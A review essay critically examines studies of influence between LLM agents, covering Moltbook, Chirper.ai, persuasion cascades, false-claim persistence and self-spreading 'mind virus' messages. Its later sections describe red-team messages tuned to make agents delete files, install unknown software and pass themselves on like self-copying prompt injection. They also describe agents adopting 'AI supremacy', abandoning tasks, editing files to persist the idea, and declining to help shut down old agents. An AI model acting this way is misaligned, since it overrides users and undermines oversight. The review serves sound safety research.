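The highest early scores on Moltbook probably reflect manipulation of the vote count rather than what agents liked. Zhang and colleagues report a post with 730,718 upvotes in a dataset of 27,269 agents, but no post has more than 7,858 in the later and much larger dataset of Zerhoudi and colleagues. Another Moltbook post had publicised a flaw in the voting system that allowed many votes at once.

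### Do upvotes and hostility change what agents do?

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that upvotes influence agents as they do people. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. They interpret the results as showing that agents respond strongly to social rewards and post more after success. But on average, only 30.6% of an agent's posts came after its most upvoted one.

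Feng and colleagues use 50% as the neutral benchmark, which is too high for agents that post little. If every post is equally likely to be the most popular, an agent with n posts will on average have written this share of them afterwards:

(n − 1)/(2n)

If upvotes had no effect, the expected share would be 25% for an agent with two posts, 33% for one with three, and close to 50% for one with many. The observed average could therefore arise without any such effect. The share was higher among popular agents, at 40% to 60%, but this could be because those agents posted more.

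After their most popular post, 73.5% of agents also wrote posts that were less similar to their profile descriptions. The average similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical, fell from 0.343 to 0.240. But agents' posts became less similar to their descriptions over time anyway, perhaps because many agents began by introducing themselves. To attribute the drop to upvotes, researchers would need to compare these agents with others that had been posting for as long but received few votes.

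Feng and colleagues also used a language model to label hostile posts and comments on Moltbook and Reddit. Posts that attacked another user were about equally common on both sites, but hostile comments were much rarer on Moltbook. The researchers say agents tend to withdraw from conflict, since 99.4% of hostile comments received no reply. But hardly any comments on Moltbook received replies, so the lack of replies to hostile ones isn't evidence that agents avoid conflict.

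Hostility did seem to spread. Under hostile posts, 14.6% of comments were hostile, compared with 5.2% under other posts. After a hostile first comment, 11.6% of later comments were hostile, compared with 3.0% otherwise. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a similar pattern in their data, where 29.8% of toxic comments appeared under toxic posts, although only 3.1% of all posts and comments were toxic.

A divisive topic could also explain this by provoking both the post and the comments, or one aggressive account could have commented several times. Ten accounts wrote 20.5% of the toxic, manipulative or malicious material that Zerhoudi and colleagues identified. Feng and colleagues give no equivalent figures for contagion on Reddit, so it is unclear whether hostility spreads more easily among agents than among people.

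Claims about other emotions are less reliable because they depend heavily on the software used to label the emotions. Dube and colleagues found that fear accounted for 42.6% of the posts and comments that expressed an emotion, while Brach and colleagues found that it was the main emotion in about 0.4% of such posts.

### What determined the agents' posts?

Dube and colleagues analysed 361,605 Moltbook posts and inspected everything that one representative agent received as input. Before the agent read any posts, its context window contained about 25,300 tokens, including general instructions, tool descriptions, notes on its past activity and identity files describing its character. A typical post of 200 tokens made up less than 0.8% of the total. By default, the agent didn't save the posts it read to its memory file, so any effect they had ended with that visit.

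Dube and colleagues conclude from this that identity files, instructions and the structure of the context window largely determine what agents write. This would explain why so many agents discussed their own memory and existence, since their identity files contained lines such as "You're becoming someone." However, a text's share of the context is a poor measure of its influence, because a one-line question can determine the whole answer even after long instructions. Agents in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues also forgot less quickly, because their sessions stayed open between visits and OpenClaw summarised older material only when the context window was full.

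That experiment tested the influence of the files directly. Wilson and colleagues ran 13 of their own agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One had the default settings. Four had different personality files, four ran on different models, and four had different rules for autonomy and memory. The table gives the range of results within each group:

| What differed between agents | Average length in words | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences |
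|---|---|---|
| Personality file | 9–261 | 3–33 |
| Model | 96–216 | 14–20 |
| Rules and memory | 66–93 | 5–7 |
| Nothing (default agent) | 92 | 11 |

Personality files made the most difference, partly because they contained instructions to behave differently. The agent that averaged nine words had instructions to speak rarely, and the one that disagreed most had a combative character. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since there was only one agent per setting. Wilson and colleagues measured style and activity, so an agent with a fixed tone could still have changed its views in response to other posts.

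Moltbook's own instructions had larger-scale effects. Around 1 March, the company added a line to the checklist telling agents not to post "just because it's been a while". Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616. The new checklist also included a step for upvoting, and the share of comments with upvotes rose slightly, from 4.4% to 4.8%. Earlier advice to upvote, in a separate reference file, had little visible effect.

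These are before-and-after comparisons without a control group, and the March figures cover only four days after the change. But they show why persuasion is hard to identify on such a site. When thousands of agents download the same file, they can all start doing something new at once without influencing one another.

### How agents answered manipulative posts

Agents on Moltbook came across a lot of manipulation. 10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts and labelled 12.88% of them manipulative, meaning they used covert pressure, false authority or urgency to steer beliefs or behaviour. 10a Labs warns that this category may be too broad. The figure measures exposure to manipulation, not whether it worked.

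Zhang and colleagues examined the responses. They searched for wording typical of attacks, such as hidden commands, attempts to obtain private data and social engineering. They then sorted the responses to these posts:

- Philosophical engagement (17.0%): the agent discussed the post as an interesting idea.
- Defensive (7.5%): the agent warned others or reported the post.
- Compliant (4.9%): the agent went along with the post.

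The remaining 70.6% fell into none of these groups. It is also unclear whether the percentages are shares of responses or of attacks, because Zhang and colleagues describe the 17.0% figure for philosophical engagement both ways. The two shares can differ. If ten attacks get 100 responses, and the 17 philosophical ones all answer the same attack, then 17% of responses are philosophical but only 10% of attacks get a philosophical response.

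Zhang and colleagues argue that the training that makes models thoughtful also makes them vulnerable, because they discuss dangerous content when they should be wary of it. But an agent can discuss an idea without accepting it, and a comment that agrees to do something doesn't show that the agent did it. Philosophical talk was also common across Moltbook, where 29.2% of posts used terms such as "consciousness" or "autonomy". To show that manipulation provoked such talk, the researchers would need the same breakdown for harmless posts.

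The results may also reflect the four accounts that flooded the site on 5 February, the last day of this dataset. The accounts certainly affected another finding, that attack posts averaged 309 points and other posts 51. The search flagged at most 15,915 posts, so the four highest-scoring ones contributed at least 174 points to the average of 309. Three of those four came from the accounts that Li identified.

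An unnamed agent ran a small field test by publishing a post that hid a harmless request for a particular reply. This kind of test can show which agents act on text they happen to read, but it measures susceptibility to prompt injection, not persuasion.

### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai provides better evidence of influence, because its agents kept a record of their actions and the data cover a year. Agents there tended to choose like-minded contacts, as people do. Hashemi and Macy compared the content of agents' posts and found that agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow similar agents as dissimilar ones. The agents were already similar when they connected, so that similarity can't be the result of later influence.

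The similarity between connected agents then grew about sixfold over a year, even among agents that had started without a backstory. Meanwhile, agents' posts moved away from their backstories. Hashemi and Macy see this as consistent with social influence, but they stress that their study is descriptive and doesn't establish causes.

Alternatively, all the agents may have been converging on the same style, regardless of whom they followed. Software for detecting AI-written text identified their posts more easily as time went on, which fits this explanation. Comparing connected agents with unconnected ones over the same months would help to separate the two explanations. Adding the posts and views of an agent's contacts to the backstory modestly improved predictions of the agent's political leaning, raising the score from 64 to 69 out of 100, but agents' preference for like-minded contacts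 could account for that.

About 31% of agents posted something toxic at least once. As in human networks, many moderately toxic accounts produced most of the toxic material, but these accounts were less likely to cluster together than in human networks. On a scale from 0 (no sorting) to 1 (complete separation), toxic and non-toxic agents scored 0.06, compared with 0.13 to 0.15 in two human networks. Agents also sorted less by politics, scoring 0.13 compared with 0.58 among people.

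Toxic agents received somewhat more engagement than others overall, but 80% of them got slightly more on their non-toxic posts than on their toxic ones. The other 20% got far more on their toxic posts, so a small group of agents might spread toxic content widely even if most don't.

Hashemi and Macy also asked 500 agents whether they would share one of their own toxic posts again. Agents that first had to consider the possible harm were 43% less willing to do so. People likewise became less willing to share false headlines after judging their accuracy. Both results are based on stated intentions.

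### Did ideas spread, or did agents just repeat them?

To show that an idea spread, researchers would have to find that agents that had read it repeated it more often than similar agents that hadn't. None of these studies makes that comparison. They mostly document repetition on Moltbook, and much of that repetition has a simpler explanation.

For example, agents called their owners "my human". The phrase resembled wording in Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today", but it could easily have looked like slang that agents were picking up from one another. According to Li, it appeared in 17.2% of posts before the outage and 4.4% after the restart.

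A lot of other material was duplicated. Zhang and colleagues classed about half of the comments in their data as copies of templates. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 64.1% of posts in Moltbook's largest community, which held 63% of all posts, were automated commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens. Feng and colleagues found that posts within a community often shared a format, and that formats differed between communities. They interpret this as agents adapting to local norms, as people do, but it could also happen if each community attracted agents with similar instructions.

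The famous themes didn't keep growing either. Li found that 88.3% of the items about consciousness were new posts, not replies. This looks more like broadcasting than discussion, although an agent could have written its post after reading another's. All six themes became less common after the outage, by factors of about 1.5 to 7. Crustafarianism fell from 0.51% of posts to 0.18%. Li argues that the themes depended on people to keep them going, but the agents could also have stopped posting about them on their own.

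Li also estimated how quickly the influence of a first post fades as agents reply to one another. In threads started by irregular accounts, average length fell from 119 words in the first post to 16 words two levels down. In threads started by regular accounts, it fell from 67 to 38. But length is a poor measure of whether ideas persist, since a 16-word reply can repeat the main claim of a long post. Researchers can track the claim itself in laboratory chains.

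The growing similarity on Chirper.ai and the hostile threads on Moltbook are the most plausible cases of real influence between agents. Neither shows an idea passing through several agents in turn. That alone doesn't set agents apart from people, because most people's posts also spread no further than one hop.

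## Does persuasion travel beyond the first listener?

An agent can influence others with an idea it picked up from someone else, even when nobody has told it to persuade them. In experiments so far, this influence is usually much weaker than the original persuader's. False claims can outlast the agent that invented them, mainly because its articles stay online for others to find. None of these experiments had people do the same tasks.

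### One persuader in a small network

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* reports 4,400 simulations of networks of 18 to 42 agents. The researchers copied the shapes of five real Twitter networks and filled them with agents running GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each run lasted ten rounds and was about one of 55 policy statements, such as "Voting should be mandatory in national elections." In half the runs, a single persuader argued for the statement from the most-followed position in the network. The other half added a second persuader, relatively far from the first, that argued against it.

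The persuaders acted first in each round. The other agents then saw up to ten posts and could respond with actions such as posting, commenting, reposting, liking or following. They didn't see one another's new posts until the next round. Finally, the researchers measured each agent's stance score (higher means more agreement).

With one persuader, 53.4% of GPT-4o agents became converts, meaning their score rose by at least 0.10 and ended at 0.60 or higher. The persuader did worse on statements about cultural and social norms, such as that children should always defer to their parents. Both GPT models leaned against these statements before the simulation, and their agents' average score was still below neutral at the end.

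The 53.4% may be too high because of how the researchers set up the agents. They gave each agent a starting score between 0.1 and 0.9, based on how close it was to the persuader in the network, and described the score in words in its instructions. But in runs with one persuader, the descriptions only ranged from no strong opinion to strongly agreeing. A score of 0.35 is close to "lean to disagree" on the seven-option scale, yet the researchers told an agent with that score that it was starting to lean towards agreeing, so its score could rise before anyone had persuaded it. Runs without a persuader would have shown how much the instructions alone changed the scores, but the study had none.

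A lone persuader had less effect in the densest network, which had 65% of all possible connections, than in the other four, which had 10% to 26%. Depending on the model, 22% to 52% of agents in the densest network moved at least 0.10 towards the persuader, compared with 69% to 83% in the others. The researchers suggest that other agents' posts drowned out the persuader. However, nearly all agents in the densest network started out somewhat or strongly agreeing, so they had less room to move.

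### Two opposed persuaders

When a second persuader argued the other side, average scores ended much closer to the answer the model gives with no persona and no posts to read. The share of GPT-4o agents that ended up against the statement rose from 4.5% to 25.5%.

With two persuaders, 57.8% of GPT-4o agents started near neutral and then swung between the two sides, about three times the share with one persuader. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share with two persuaders was 69.6%. These swings could be small, since an agent whose score alternately rose and fell by 0.02 for ten rounds would count. More agents could also qualify with two persuaders because their starting scores clustered around neutral.

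Density had the opposite effect in these runs. Between 49% and 68% of agents in the dense network moved towards the first persuader, compared with 37% to 55% in the other networks. The researchers think that dense connections reinforce whichever side takes the lead. However, the runs included only one dense network, so some other feature of that network could explain the difference.

In a small additional test, the researchers reversed the opening statement but kept the network and the agents' places in it the same. The average movement reversed direction in three of the four combinations of model and number of persuaders. The persuaders' argument therefore seems to have mattered more than their place in the network.

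### Separating persuaders from relays

An agent might change its view because it read the persuader's own posts or because a relay, an agent that had taken up the persuader's position, passed that position on. To separate these, the researchers counted how often each agent encountered each side's position in either way during a round. They then fitted a regression, which for two persuaders has the form

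Δb = α + β₁D₁ + β₂D₂ + γ₁R₁ + γ₂R₂ + ε.

Here Δb is the change in the agent's stance score in that round. D₁ and D₂ count posts that came directly from the first and second persuader, and R₁ and R₂ count relayed ones. The constant α captures any general drift, and ε is the change that the counts don't explain. Each coefficient estimates the change in score associated with one more exposure of that kind, if the other counts stay the same:

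| Model | Direct, for | Direct, against | Relayed, for | Relayed, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.0055 | −0.0069 | −0.0003 | −0.0017 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.0042 | −0.0055 | +0.0004 | −0.0022 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.0025 | −0.0037 | +0.0005 | −0.0004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.0031 | −0.0050 | +0.0002 | −0.0053 |

These numbers are small, but an agent saw about 50 direct posts from each side during a run. Over ten rounds, these add up to a shift of 0.16 to 0.26 towards the first persuader and 0.22 to 0.32 towards the second. The two shifts largely cancel out, which fits the finding that views settled near the model's prior. Relays of the opposing side's posts add only 0.015 to 0.053, and relays of the supporting side's posts had no consistent effect. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, one relayed post against the statement counted about as much as a direct one.

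These are associations, because the researchers didn't assign exposures at random. An agent already moving towards one side may follow more accounts on that side and so see more of their posts. The direct estimates kept the same sign when the researchers adjusted for the agent, round, network, topic and previous score. The estimates for opposing relays were less stable. They lost statistical significance after adjustment for network and topic, then regained it once the previous score was included.

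With one persuader, exposure barely predicted movement. No coefficient was larger than 0.0009 in any version of the analysis, and some changed sign between versions. This undermines the claim in the paper's title that cascades drive persuasion. In a cascade, agents that adopt an idea cause others to adopt it. But relays didn't predict movement in the runs with one persuader, and they had far less total effect than direct posts in the runs with two. The results look more like a broadcast, with relays adding a small effect.

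The lack of an association doesn't prove that exposure had no effect. Agents may have responded to the first few posts and ignored the rest, and a regression that weights every post equally could miss that. GPT-4o agents' scores did rise early and then level off. The statements also contained no request to pass them on, unlike ideas designed to make agents spread them.

Agents rarely announced these shifts in their posts, but they seemed to echo the persuaders. By the second or third round, 94% of their messages used a persuasion principle, such as social proof, that a persuader had already used. However, the researchers distinguished only six principles, so many of these matches could be coincidence.

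### Passing a conclusion down a chain

Second-hand influence is easier to isolate when researchers control which agents see the original message. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) did this with chains in which each agent passed its conclusion to the next. The first agent read a few real comments from the social network Threads that all favored one side, and its opinion moved toward whichever side the comments favored.

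When later agents couldn't see the comments, the shift shrank by 54% over two handoffs. If each handoff removed the same proportion, about 68% (√0.46) of the shift would survive each one, and about 10% of the original shift would remain after six. More of the shift survived when every agent could see the comments. The agents almost never restated the comments' claims, so later agents who couldn't see the comments adopted a slanted conclusion without knowing where it came from.

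Influence may not shrink at every step. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), persuasion on subjective questions became more successful as chains grew from one hop to two or three, then levelled off or declined at four. On questions with a right answer, persuasion weakened along the chain.

The instructions can also determine how accurately agents pass on a message. In one experiment, a chain of 15 agents preserved a rumour well, but the prompt had told them to pass it on "as accurately as possible." *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated the experiment without this instruction and concluded that the accuracy had come from the prompt, not from how agents naturally communicate.

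In group discussions, an agent's influence depends partly on how often it disagrees. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), groups of three agents debated questions after one of them had read a false passage. The agents ran on three open-weight models and were not instructed to deceive. Agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent were no more likely to adopt its answer than that of any other agent they disagreed with. But the misinformed agent disagreed with a given partner 50% to 93% of the time, compared with 7% to 39% for the others, so it had more chances to persuade someone. Others also adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

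### When the source falls silent

A false claim can outlast its source if other agents keep repeating it. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, asked groups of five agents to work out where an object had ended up. Each agent had seen only some of the object's moves. The groups ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Grok 4.5. When every agent was honest, a majority found the right location in 72.5% of runs. When one key witness lied, this fell to 14.2%.

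In a follow-up with GPT-5.5, the lying witness gave its false account and left before the discussion. The remaining four agents reached a correct majority in about 31% of runs, compared with 78% when the witness left without saying anything useful. The honest agents had kept the false account in the discussion by repeating it.

False accounts also travelled further than true ones in the main experiment. By the third round of discussion, agents that relied only on the false account were on average 2.7 steps removed from the original, compared with 1.3 for the true one. This doesn't show that falsehoods spread more easily among agents in general, because every false account made the wrong location look more recent than the right one, for example by inventing a later move. Honest witnesses to the last real move couldn't rule this out, so believing the false account was a reasonable mistake.

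A claim can also persist because its text remains available. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, using agents that had private memories and shared a simulated web. In each run, one agent, the fabricator, promoted an invented claim to five honest agents. One of the 540 claims was that the Chinese company Xiaomi had released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan. The researchers compare the result to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory.

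Over ten rounds, the agents searched the web, read messages from their neighbours, decided whether to accept the claim and updated their memories. The fabricator published an article every round, and honest agents published one whenever they accepted the claim. When asked about the claims without any of this information, none of the ten models accepted more than 9.1% of them. By the end, honest agents accepted between 34% and 96%, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were the most resistant, and Qwen3 32B was the least.

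One GPT-5.5 agent was unsure about the wristband at first because only one article mentioned it. In the next round, the agent found three, one by the fabricator and two by honest agents that had believed the claim. It took these as confirmation and published one of its own.

To test persistence, Yu and colleagues removed the fabricator halfway through runs with two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point. Keeping the fabricator active would have added at most 2.6 points.

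Agents seem to have been persuaded mainly through the shared web. In tests with Qwen3 8B, they accepted 85.0% of claims when they could only search the web, 27.5% when they could only talk to one another and 6.6% when they only had their memories. When honest agents couldn't publish articles, acceptance was still 83.1%, compared with 84.4% when they could. So relays like those in the wristband example could persuade an agent, but the fabricator's own articles were enough to produce nearly the same acceptance rate.

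The low figure for memory doesn't show that memory is harmless, because agents with only their memories never saw the fabricator's case and had little to remember. A better test would delete the false articles after agents had accepted the claim, but Yu and colleagues left them online. Their experiment shows that false beliefs persist while false articles remain available, but it doesn't show whether agents would keep those beliefs from memory alone.

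The beliefs did affect later advice. When Yu and colleagues asked agents for three recommendations, such as three wristbands, the invented item appeared in 13% to 76% of answers, depending on the model and whether it searched the web again.

People might also believe several articles about an ordinary new product, so accepting claims that the researchers classed as impossible is a better sign of gullibility. Four Qwen models accepted 82.4% of these claims on average, compared with 97.8% of highly plausible ones. But some of the "impossible" claims were partly about what someone had written. One concerned a paper that supposedly identified the largest prime number. Although there is no largest prime, someone could still write a paper claiming to have found it.

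### Which corrections worked?

Yu and colleagues tested two precautions, which were in place from the start, and two corrections, which they introduced after the fabricator had left. The results for Qwen3 8B were:

| Measure | Honest agents accepting the claim at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Labelling the original background pages as official | 83.4% |
| Telling agents to judge independently and assess information before relying on it | 79.7% |
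| Adding an article that disputes the claim | 57.1% |
| Sending every agent a notice that the claim is false | 27.8% |

The official labels had little chance of working, because the labelled pages never mentioned the invented item and so didn't contradict the claim. Agents saw only the top three search results, so the several articles supporting the claim could crowd out the one disputing it. Every agent received the notice, but it also told them not to treat the claim as established fact, so some may have just been following an instruction. The researchers didn't test whether a mistaken notice would make agents reject a true claim just as easily.

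A more specific warning may work better than general advice. Becker and colleagues added a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable. It raised voting accuracy by up to 18 percentage points when all three agents had read the false passage, and did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true. Adding another agent to list unsupported claims just before the vote never improved accuracy, perhaps because the other agents had already stated their answers.

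Outside observers can prevent a group from agreeing on a falsehood without helping it find the truth. When Yan and colleagues added three observers who had no first-hand evidence, groups reached a majority for the wrong location 90% less often, but they also reached a majority for the right one less often.

### Who hears a rumour first?

How far a rumour spreads also depends on where it starts. In *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*, Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4o mini agents in four friendship networks. Three had 100 members, and one, taken from Facebook, had 168. They introduced four rumours, including that someone had found a living dinosaur in Yellowstone National Park and that three ales a day could heal cancer. At each of 500 steps, one agent read its friends' posts, wrote its own and said which rumours it believed.

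The rumours reached between 0% and 83% of the agents. The dinosaur rumour spread most easily, while agents tended to reject rumours about history or engineering, possibly because the model had more information about these subjects. All four rumours spread when they started with the agents that had the most friends and those agents also posted most often. The rumours did not spread far when both the starting agents and the agents that posted were chosen at random.

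*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern with Gemini 3.5 Flash. False information spread faster and further when it came from well-connected agents, and often stayed at the edge of the network when it started there. True information also spread better from the centre. This resembles Twitter, where a post's popularity often depends on one large broadcast.

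In Hu and colleagues' experiment, rumours spread most in a sparsely connected network, where up to half of the agents believed one. Rumours spread less in the densely connected Facebook network, and the researchers attribute this partly to agents seeing a wider range of posts. However, every network had the same total of 500 turns, so agents in the Facebook network had about three each, while those in the others had five. The dinosaur rumour was still spreading steadily over time, so having fewer turns may explain some of the difference. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the shape of the network made little difference to final acceptance for most models, presumably because every agent could search the same web.

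The prompts also partly determined how far rumours spread, because Hu and colleagues told each agent how readily to believe and forward them. The most cautious agents would accept only confirmed or well-examined information, while the most receptive would believe a rumour "even if there are doubts or criticisms." Rumours spread further when all the agents were receptive. The 83% therefore depends on the characters the researchers wrote as well as on GPT-4o mini, and it is weak evidence of whether agents believe rumours more readily than people do.

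## Can an idea make agents spread it?

A chain letter spreads because it includes a request to pass it on. Researchers have written similar messages for AI agents, and some of them passed through 20 agents in a row. But the messages spread well only in favourable conditions, and a short warning stopped nearly all of them.

The researchers call an idea or goal a mind virus if it spreads by getting the agents that adopt it to pass it on. It may also change their behaviour in other ways, harmful or not. The policy statements in the earlier network simulations contained no request to pass them on, whereas passing on a mind virus is part of what the agent adopts.

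### A team of coding agents

The first experiment, from 2026, used a team of six agents on a shared software project. One agent started with the idea in its system prompt and could only message the others. The other five started without the idea. Each had coding tasks, tools for running commands and editing files, and a private memory file.

The researchers tested six ideas. The two harmless ones were concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems. The other four were the supremacy of China, of Germany and of the United States, and "AI supremacy", the view that AI should be free of human control.

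At the end of each session, the teammates received a notice that their context was about to disappear and that they should save whatever mattered to them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored each memory file from 0 to 3. A file that only retold a story about whales scored 1, while one that added the agent's own arguments or proposed action scored 2 or 3. The researchers preferred memory files to messages because agents sometimes sounded convinced in conversation without adopting the idea. However, the agents were also instructed to record "ideas from teammates", so some may have written the idea down simply because they were thorough.

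DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash took up the idea of AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. The harmless ideas spread more widely. In one run, agents wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, although they had no access to email.

The idea of AI supremacy changed what Gemini 3 Flash agents did as well as what they wrote. In one run they abandoned their tasks, wrote manifestos and edited files to make the idea persist. Seriously harmful actions were rare, and agents went as far as sending commands to a network server in only one of 20 runs. They more often discussed converting or "purging" teammates that hadn't joined, even when both agents in the conversation had started without the idea. Much of their writing resembled science fiction, so they may have been partly playing a role.

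The first agent did much of the spreading itself. When the idea could reach some agents only through another agent, it spread much less. As in the earlier network simulations, the spread in the team experiment therefore looks more like a broadcast than a cascade.

### A chain of brief meetings

To test longer routes, the researchers had agents meet in pairs, with ten turns each. They erased the agents' contexts after every meeting, so an idea survived only if an agent had saved it to a file. Each agent could edit a memory file, which started empty, and an identity file, which described its character and formed part of its system prompt. The identity file normally began with the standard text from OpenClaw, the program that most Moltbook agents used.

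The first agent had the message in its identity file and met a batch of new agents in separate sessions. A language model then checked whether each new agent had both adopted the idea and saved text that would probably make it spread the idea in its next session. The researchers dropped the agents that hadn't and divided the next batch equally among the adopters. The adoption rate at each hop therefore estimates how likely an adopter is to convert a new agent.

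Some messages promoted ideologies, while four others asked agents to save a cryptocurrency advertisement, secretly label code changes, delete a user's files or install software from an unknown source. The researchers tuned these four messages until they all spread among both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents. They failed to produce a message that spread among Haiku agents and made them leak secrets, though they had some success with Gemini.

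After a small drop at the second hop, adoption of the four action messages stayed roughly constant. Attempts to spread them ended as follows:

| Agent spreading the message | New agent adopted it | Spreader failed, for example by not mentioning it | New agent didn't accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later adopter, message in identity file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later adopter, message in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

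Later adopters with the message in their identity file failed to pass it on about as often as new agents rejected it. When these adopters made a proper attempt, they succeeded about 71% of the time (55 out of 77), compared with 62% for the first agent. The message didn't become less persuasive along the chain, but a chain continued only where the message had already succeeded, so the later figures give more weight to the most favourable combinations of message and model.

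### When does an idea grow?

Suppose that each adopter meets k new agents and converts each of them with probability p. On average, it produces

R = pk

new adopters. The number of adopters grows from one hop to the next if R is greater than 1, which means that

k > 1/p.

If the chance p that a meeting produces a new adopter is 0.16, for example, the spread grows on average only if each adopter has more than 6.25 meetings. With ten meetings, each adopter produces an average of 1.6 new ones, so the fifth hop has 1.6⁵ ≈ 10 new adopters. With five meetings, each produces only 0.8, so the fifth hop has 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, and the idea dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first. The same formula applies to human cascades.

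The condition assumes that p is the same at every hop, that all adopters have the same number of meetings and that they keep the idea until those meetings. It also assumes that adopters meet only agents that haven't adopted the idea. In a finite network, adopters increasingly meet one another as the idea spreads, so growth slows and eventually stops. The condition treats each meeting as a separate chance of adoption, however many others have already adopted the idea, whereas a group tipping point depends on that number.

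Even an idea that satisfies the condition can die out by bad luck. With p = 0.16 and ten independent meetings, the first adopter converts nobody 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 17% of the time. The overall chance of dying out, q, also includes cases in which every new adopter's own chain ends:

q = (0.84 + 0.16q)¹⁰.

The solution is about 0.31, so nearly a third of such ideas would disappear even though the average number of adopters grows.

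The value of 0.16 is only an example. Adopters kept the action messages in their identity files in 88% of later attempts and in other files in the remaining 12%. Weighting the success rates accordingly gives

p ≈ 0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50.

At that rate, an idea would spread to more and more agents if each adopter met more than two new ones. But this figure comes from messages the researchers selected for their ability to spread, and from agents that mostly had nothing else to do. On a busy network, p could be far lower. Halving p doubles the number of meetings needed, so a precaution that lowers p can stop the growth without protecting every agent.

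### What survives ten hops?

An agent can keep passing something on after the original idea has largely disappeared. The first test in the chain used the coding team's messages. AI supremacy and German supremacy failed to convert even the first new agents, and concern for whales lasted only a few hops. The other three ideas reached the tenth hop, but the agents showed little sign of holding the original views.

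The researchers measured those views by asking questions that didn't mention the message and scoring the answers from 0 to 2. In one question, a supposed user wanted tips on shutting down some outdated agents and moving to a newer model. An agent that had adopted the AI welfare idea declined to advise, citing what it had read about the worth of other minds, and scored 2.

The researchers then tuned new messages for the chain. Some kept most of their ideology for ten hops. For others, the ideology score fell, but agents kept adopting them at about the same rate. A message about American dominance turned into a remark about the hardware and operating system the agents ran on. A call for AI rights became a habit of taking the next agent seriously and asking it to do the same.

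One cause was the standard identity file, which agents were often reluctant to replace. They combined the new ideology with the file's advice about being helpful, which diluted the ideology. The other was that agents tended to reword the message into a form they found more acceptable.

Stories also change when people retell them, but in human transmission chains the experimenter asks each participant to retell the story, so the chain continues whether or not the participant wants to pass it on. The agent chain could continue only if the urge to pass something on was transmitted too, and that urge often lasted longer than the content. The experiment didn't include people, so we don't know whether the same would happen with them.

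The result also differs from the earlier chains in which agents passed on a conclusion and the shift in opinion shrank along the way. Those chains measured how strongly agents leaned to one side, whereas an adoption rate measures how many agents keep spreading something. A mind virus can therefore have a stable adoption rate even as its original message fades, as happened here.

Changes to a message can also help it spread. When the researchers ran the four action messages for 20 hops, all four survived. Two accumulated changes, while the surviving versions of the other two were mostly identical to the original. In another test with 50 new meetings per version, some altered versions spread better than the originals. In this experiment, the researchers erased every file except the identity file between hops. Agents with more varied files might produce different changes or lose the message.

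### Persuasion or self-copying instructions?

The action messages changed little because agents usually copied them word for word. In this respect, they resemble self-copying prompt injection, in which planted text gets an agent to repeat it in its output, and the next agent reads that output and does the same. The text spreads like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. It doesn't need to contain an argument as long as each agent treats it as an instruction.

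In earlier simulations, self-copying injections spread quickly at first and then levelled off, as the growth condition would predict for a finite population. GPT-4o wasn't inherently safer than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and once compromised it carried out the attack more effectively. One proposed defence labels each agent's output so that the next agent can tell it apart from the user's instructions. Rewording can also stop an injection that depends on exact text, but it is less effective against an idea that an agent can express in its own words.

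A mind virus combines persuasion with instruction. A new agent often has to be persuaded to adopt the message, and many refuse. But once the message is in an agent's identity file, the agent starts its next session with the message in its system prompt. It may then pass the message on because it is following instructions, without being persuaded again.

The difference in conversion rates between the two kinds of file supports this. Adopters that kept the message in their identity file converted 55% of new agents. Those that kept it elsewhere converted 17%, mainly because they often failed to pass it on. However, the agents chose where to save the message, and those that kept it out of their identity file may have been less convinced to begin with. Researchers could separate these explanations by placing the same message in one file or the other at random.

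### Which agents resisted?

Resistance depended on the model and the message, and a model's general ability predicted it poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely in the chain. Even when the researchers put a message in its identity file, it refused to follow the message and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, although less so when its identity file was empty. GPT-5.4 had not adopted AI supremacy in the coding team, but it was roughly as susceptible to the action messages as Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku spread harmful actions but none of the harmful ideologies.

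The researchers also varied the agents' circumstances:

- Identity: agents with empty identity files adopted the messages more often. A detailed character was no guarantee of resistance, and one agent playing a pirate installed the suspicious software and agreed to spread the message.
- Work: agents with coding tasks spread the messages less, mainly because adopters became absorbed in the tasks and forgot to pass anything on.
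- Source: agents were much more suspicious when the prompt described the meeting as part of a social network for agents.

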